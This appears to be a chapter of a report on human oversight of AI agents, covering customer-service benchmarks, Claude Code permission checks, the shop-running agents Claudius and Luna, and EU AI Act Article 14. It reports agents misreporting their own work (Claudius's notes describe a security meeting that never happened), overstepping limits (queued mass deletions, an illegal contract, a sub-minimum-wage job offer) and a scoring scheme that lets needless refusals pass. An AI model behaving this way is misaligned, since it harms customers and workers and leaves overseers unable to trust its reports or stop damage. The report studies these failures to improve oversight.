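The software company Sierra maintains τ-bench, a family of tests for customer-service agents. In the original version (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), each agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing the records of an imaginary shop or airline, and a second language model plays the customer. One of the tools transfers the customer to a human. Under the policies, the agent should use it only for requests that its other tools can't handle.

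Nobody is at the other end of the transfer, and the tool doesn't change any records. The scoring software compares the final records with the one correct result and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. A transfer is therefore right or wrong only through its effect on the records:

| What the agent does | The customer is entitled to a change | Only a person can help |
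|---|---|---|
| Makes the correct change | Pass | Not possible |
| Transfers the customer | Fail | Pass |
| Refuses and ends the conversation | Fail | Pass |
| Makes a wrong change | Fail | Fail |

The test penalises a needless transfer if the agent should have changed something. But an agent that turns a customer away can score as well as one that transfers the customer to a person. Yao and colleagues accept that an agent can pass without having followed the policy. A company that wants to track missed transfers has to count them separately, as the railway station team did with missed requests.

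In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on the first attempt. Leading models now routinely exceed 80%, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. Part of the improvement may come from a better answer key, because Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026) corrected some tasks for which the key had listed the wrong action.

On telephone calls with background noise, interruptions and a poor line, voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before they reply. If the agent mishears one letter of a name or an email address, it can't confirm who is calling, and the rest of the task fails. A rule could transfer the caller to a person after two failed attempts, much as the station robot called its operator after two unanswered offers.

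Agents also do much worse when the rules are scattered across many documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests them at an imaginary bank with 698 documents and 97 tasks. The average task requires information from 18.6 documents and nine to ten tool calls, and the agent learns about some of the tools from the documents. For example, a customer who has lost a wallet may ask the agent to freeze a card when the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. No model completed more than 39.7% even when the researchers supplied the right documents, so searching was only part of the difficulty.

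GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Sierra also reports that GPT-5.5 completed 20.6% of the tasks on all four of its attempts. If every task had the same 37.4% chance of success each time, it would have done so on only 2% of them. The failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks, so a company can find out which kinds of request its agent regularly gets wrong and send those straight to staff, whether or not the agent is unsure.

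The stronger models were also better at finding out how to escalate. When a simulated customer became frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched the bank's documents for the right transfer procedure, while weaker models carried on. Real customers may show fewer signs of frustration. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for people, and many of the customers whom the robots described earlier failed walked away.

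In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

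A right to speak to a person helps customers who notice that an AI assistant's answer is wrong, but not those who believe it. The number of conversations an assistant handles doesn't measure how many customers believe a wrong answer.

### When coding agents ask and what their users approve

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on its user's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

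At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. That share rose to more than 40% by users' 750th session. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Interrupting a software agent is also easier than interrupting the robot in the bedding shop, where clerks hesitated to break into its conversation with a customer.

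The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. These were the most common reasons for stopping work:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get test results or diagnostic information | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
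| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | They had changed their minds about the task | 5% |

Of these figures, the interruptions to supply context or corrections come closest to missed requests, because in some of those cases the agent could have asked first. Anthropic did not measure how many of the agent's questions were necessary, and it warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so a Claude model sorted the reasons. The study shows that the agent asks more when work is harder, but unlike the station trial, it can't provide counts of justified, missed and needless requests.

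Asking users to approve an AI agent's actions is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this figure doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automatic check blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

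Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the people who reach 50 requests may be the ones who click quickly. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers protecting their own files. Anthropic also sells the product and published the results to explain a change to it. Even so, a reviewer would have to refuse several times as many dangerous commands as these testers did to match the automatic check.

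Adding a human reviewer to the automatic check would have achieved little. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers refused only six of them. The testers would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the software's, so some dangerous commands are apparently hard for both people and the software to detect.

People pay more attention to larger decisions. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections probably concern the approach rather than any danger, but they suggest that people read plans. They can hardly read every command, because a developer who receives 200 requests a day and spends a minute on each would need more than three hours.

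In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for individual and team subscribers. Safe actions now go ahead without the user's approval. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. The station robot's rules for calling its operator also relied on simple counts.

### Shops run by an agent

An AI agent that runs a shop makes many kinds of decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes one, called Claudius, that sold snacks and other goods to the company's employees in San Francisco, and later in New York and London. Claudius took orders over the office messaging system. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, an AI testing company whose staff did the physical work in San Francisco.

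Andon Labs then gave another agent, Luna, a budget of $100,000 to open and run a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The agent chose the stock and hired the staff, though Andon Labs formally employs them. The table shows who made some of the more important decisions in the two projects:

| Decision | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
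| Paying for stock (Project Vend, second phase) | A person, every time | The agent had no means of paying |
| Where customers should send money | The agent | For a time, it gave them an account it had made up |
| Discounts and free goods | The agent, later with an AI "chief executive" | Many sales at a loss in the first phase |
| A contract fixing the price of onions in advance | Both agents, until an employee objected | It would have broken a US law of 1958 |
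| Offering an employee $10 an hour as a security guard | The agent, until an employee objected | The pay was below California's minimum wage |
| Dismissing a shop worker (Andon Market) | The agent recommended it, and people reviewed it | The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts |

Purchases reached a person because the agent couldn't make them alone. The onion contract and the security job reached a person only because an employee happened to read the messages and knew the law. In a small shop, contracts, job offers and payment details are rare enough for a person to approve each one, and mistakes in them can be expensive. Discounts are too frequent for that, but a rule in the till software that refuses any sale below cost would have prevented most of the losses without calling anybody.

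Anthropic tried sending its shopkeeping agent's financial decisions to another agent instead, the "chief executive" Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic concluded that they shared many blind spots. It worked better to make the shopkeeping agent look up prices and delivery times before it answered a customer.

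An agent's own record of a consultation can't be trusted either. In the first phase, Claudius claimed to be a person in a blue blazer and, when employees questioned this, tried to send many emails to the company's security staff. Anthropic reports that its notes then described a meeting with security that never took place. If an agent needs a person's approval, that approval should come through a system the agent can't write to.

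The dismissal at Andon Market was an unusual kind of missed request. The agent had written a policy under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days led to a formal warning, but then lost track of it. The worker's lateness continued until Andon Labs told the agent to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was a good fit. "We had to remind her to act," the company wrote. A calendar program that counted late arrivals would have flagged the third one regardless of what the agent remembered.

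Hiring received less human attention than firing. Andon Labs' agent advertised the job at the company's Stockholm café, interviewed applicants by telephone and made offers by itself, according to Fortune (2026). In San Francisco, the agent offered some people work after one call of five to 15 minutes, and it turned down computer science students because they had no retail experience (The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, 2026). Employers know whom they have dismissed, and those workers can complain, but an applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects usually doesn't know that anything went wrong. A person should therefore check a sample of the rejections.

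The handoff can also fail in the opposite direction, when an employee needs the agent. Customers at Andon Market order by talking to the agent on a telephone. The Next Web reports that two visitors tried to buy mugs in June 2026 while the agent was offline, and the employee in the shop couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised it. The visitors exchanged emails with the agent for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

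In Stockholm, café staff served as a check on the agent. It ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode (Willison, 2026). The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". They also had to deal with its demands. One barista told the news agency AFP that the agent sent messages at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself (Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, 2026). An agent can send messages with almost no effort, so the owner has to limit when and how often it may do so.

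### Robot findings that apply to agents

Software agents' requests for help are useful, but like the robots, agents don't always ask when they should. Coding agents ask more often when tasks are harder, yet neither of the shop agents noticed anything wrong with the onion contract. A company should therefore also require approval for certain actions, such as signing a contract, however confident the agent is. KnowNo's method of setting a threshold from past cases could help an agent choose between a refund and an exchange, but its guarantee might not hold after a new product is introduced or the returns policy changes.

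The fan-out formula used for delivery robots also applies to software agents. If an agent works for 45 seconds and its user then needs 30 seconds to read the result and reply, one person can keep 45 ÷ 30 + 1 = 2.5 agents busy. If the agent works for 45 minutes and needs five minutes of attention, one person can manage ten. But 45 minutes of work may take half an hour to check, which reduces the number to 2.5 again. Longer unaided work therefore lets one person supervise more agents only if checking time grows more slowly than working time. Baemin's operators could stop watching screens and wait for requests because a delivered parcel needs little checking. A program needs more because it can run and still contain a serious mistake.

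People who oversee software agents need context at least as much as the robots' operators did. For example, a common command returns a software project to its last saved version, which is harmless unless the project has changed since then, when it can destroy a day's work. Anthropic now gives its automatic check information about any such changes before the command runs, and a human reviewer needs it too. An employee who takes over a bank customer's chat from an agent needs a list of what the agent has already changed, as well as the conversation. The customer can't supply that list because customers can't see the agent using its tools.

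Confident errors need an independent second check, as they did with the delivery robots. The AI chief executive was a poor check, partly because it shared the shopkeeper's weaknesses. The automatic check on commands did much better, although it also uses software to judge software. It only had to block destructive or irreversible actions, while the chief executive also had sales targets to meet. Nobody tested the two on the same decisions, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

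Requests from agents can also arrive all at once, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout. If a company's agents handle 10,000 chats an hour and transfer 5% of them, and each transfer takes an employee ten minutes, the company needs about 83 employees to handle the transfers. If its payment system fails, the number of chats might double and the share transferred might rise to 20%, which would require about 667 employees. Coding agents avoid this problem because each user handles requests only from their own agents.

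Many agents can also make errors at the same time without requesting human help. Anthropic warned after the first phase of Project Vend that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. A human employee who misreads the refund policy affects only their own customers, but a new version of the model that misreads it affects every refund conversation as soon as it is in use.

### Speed, stopping and the lack of bystanders

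A software agent can do a lot of damage before anyone reacts. In a long session inside Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down programs in about 2,000 places and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check blocked the commands before they ran. If the commands had already started, an operator who answered within seconds, as Waymo's assistants usually do, would have been too late. Actions on this scale need approval before they run. For smaller actions, a company can add a delay, such as holding outgoing payments for an hour so that an employee can cancel them.

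Stopping is also less simple for a software agent than for most robots. A delivery robot at the edge of a pavement can usually wait for help without harming anyone. An agent that stops after freezing a customer's card but before ordering a new one leaves the customer unable to pay. In one failed task described by Yao and colleagues, a customer wanted to exchange two items, but the shop's rules allowed only one exchange per order. Once the agent had exchanged the first item, pausing would not have helped, because the rules prevented anyone from exchanging the second.

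Designers can reduce this problem by having the agent prepare all its changes and make them together at the end, so that an interruption before then leaves the records unchanged. Software also has an advantage over robots because people can often restore an earlier version of a file. Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up only 0.8% of a sample of 998,481, though that is still about 8,000 actions. The estimate relies on what a model could infer from each action, without knowing what happened afterwards.

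Finally, often nobody is nearby to notice a software agent's mistake. People at the junction in Tallinn saw the delivery robot coming, and the baristas in Stockholm saw the eggs. A wrong refund is visible only to the customer, who may prefer to keep the money. About 73% of the actions in Anthropic's sample seemed to have a person involved in some way, but the company considers this an upper limit. The share was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for simple ones (87%).

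Employees can partly make up for the lack of bystanders by checking random conversations. Suppose the agents handling 10,000 chats an hour start making the same refund mistake in 1% of them. Staff who read one chat in a hundred would find an example about once an hour, after roughly 100 wrong refunds. Without these checks, the company might not notice the mistake until it did its accounts.

### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

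Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include systems used to select job applicants, to decide on promotions and dismissals, and to assess whether people can repay a loan. Most customer-service and coding agents are not classified as high-risk, but an AI agent that manages a café and interviews baristas probably would be.

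Companies that develop high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As appropriate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias
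- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The employee at Andon Market who wasn't allowed to sell a mug would not have met the requirement for authority.

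The warning about over-reliance is sensible, but awareness may not be enough. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, and most still approved a clearly dangerous command. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anybody acts on it. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of errors independently, together they would catch only about 25%. Comparing faces is a different task from reading commands, so the real figure could be much higher. An organisation would have to measure it, for example by inserting known errors among real cases and counting how many its reviewers catch, as Anthropic did.

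The requirement for a safe stop is harder to meet when an agent is partway through a task. Pressing a stop button in the middle of a bank transfer may halt the agent but leave the customer's account in an unsafe state. To meet the requirement, the developer would have to decide in advance what happens to unfinished work.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, including hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. In the meantime, other laws address some of the same issues. EU data protection law, for example, restricts decisions that seriously affect people if software makes them without any human involvement.
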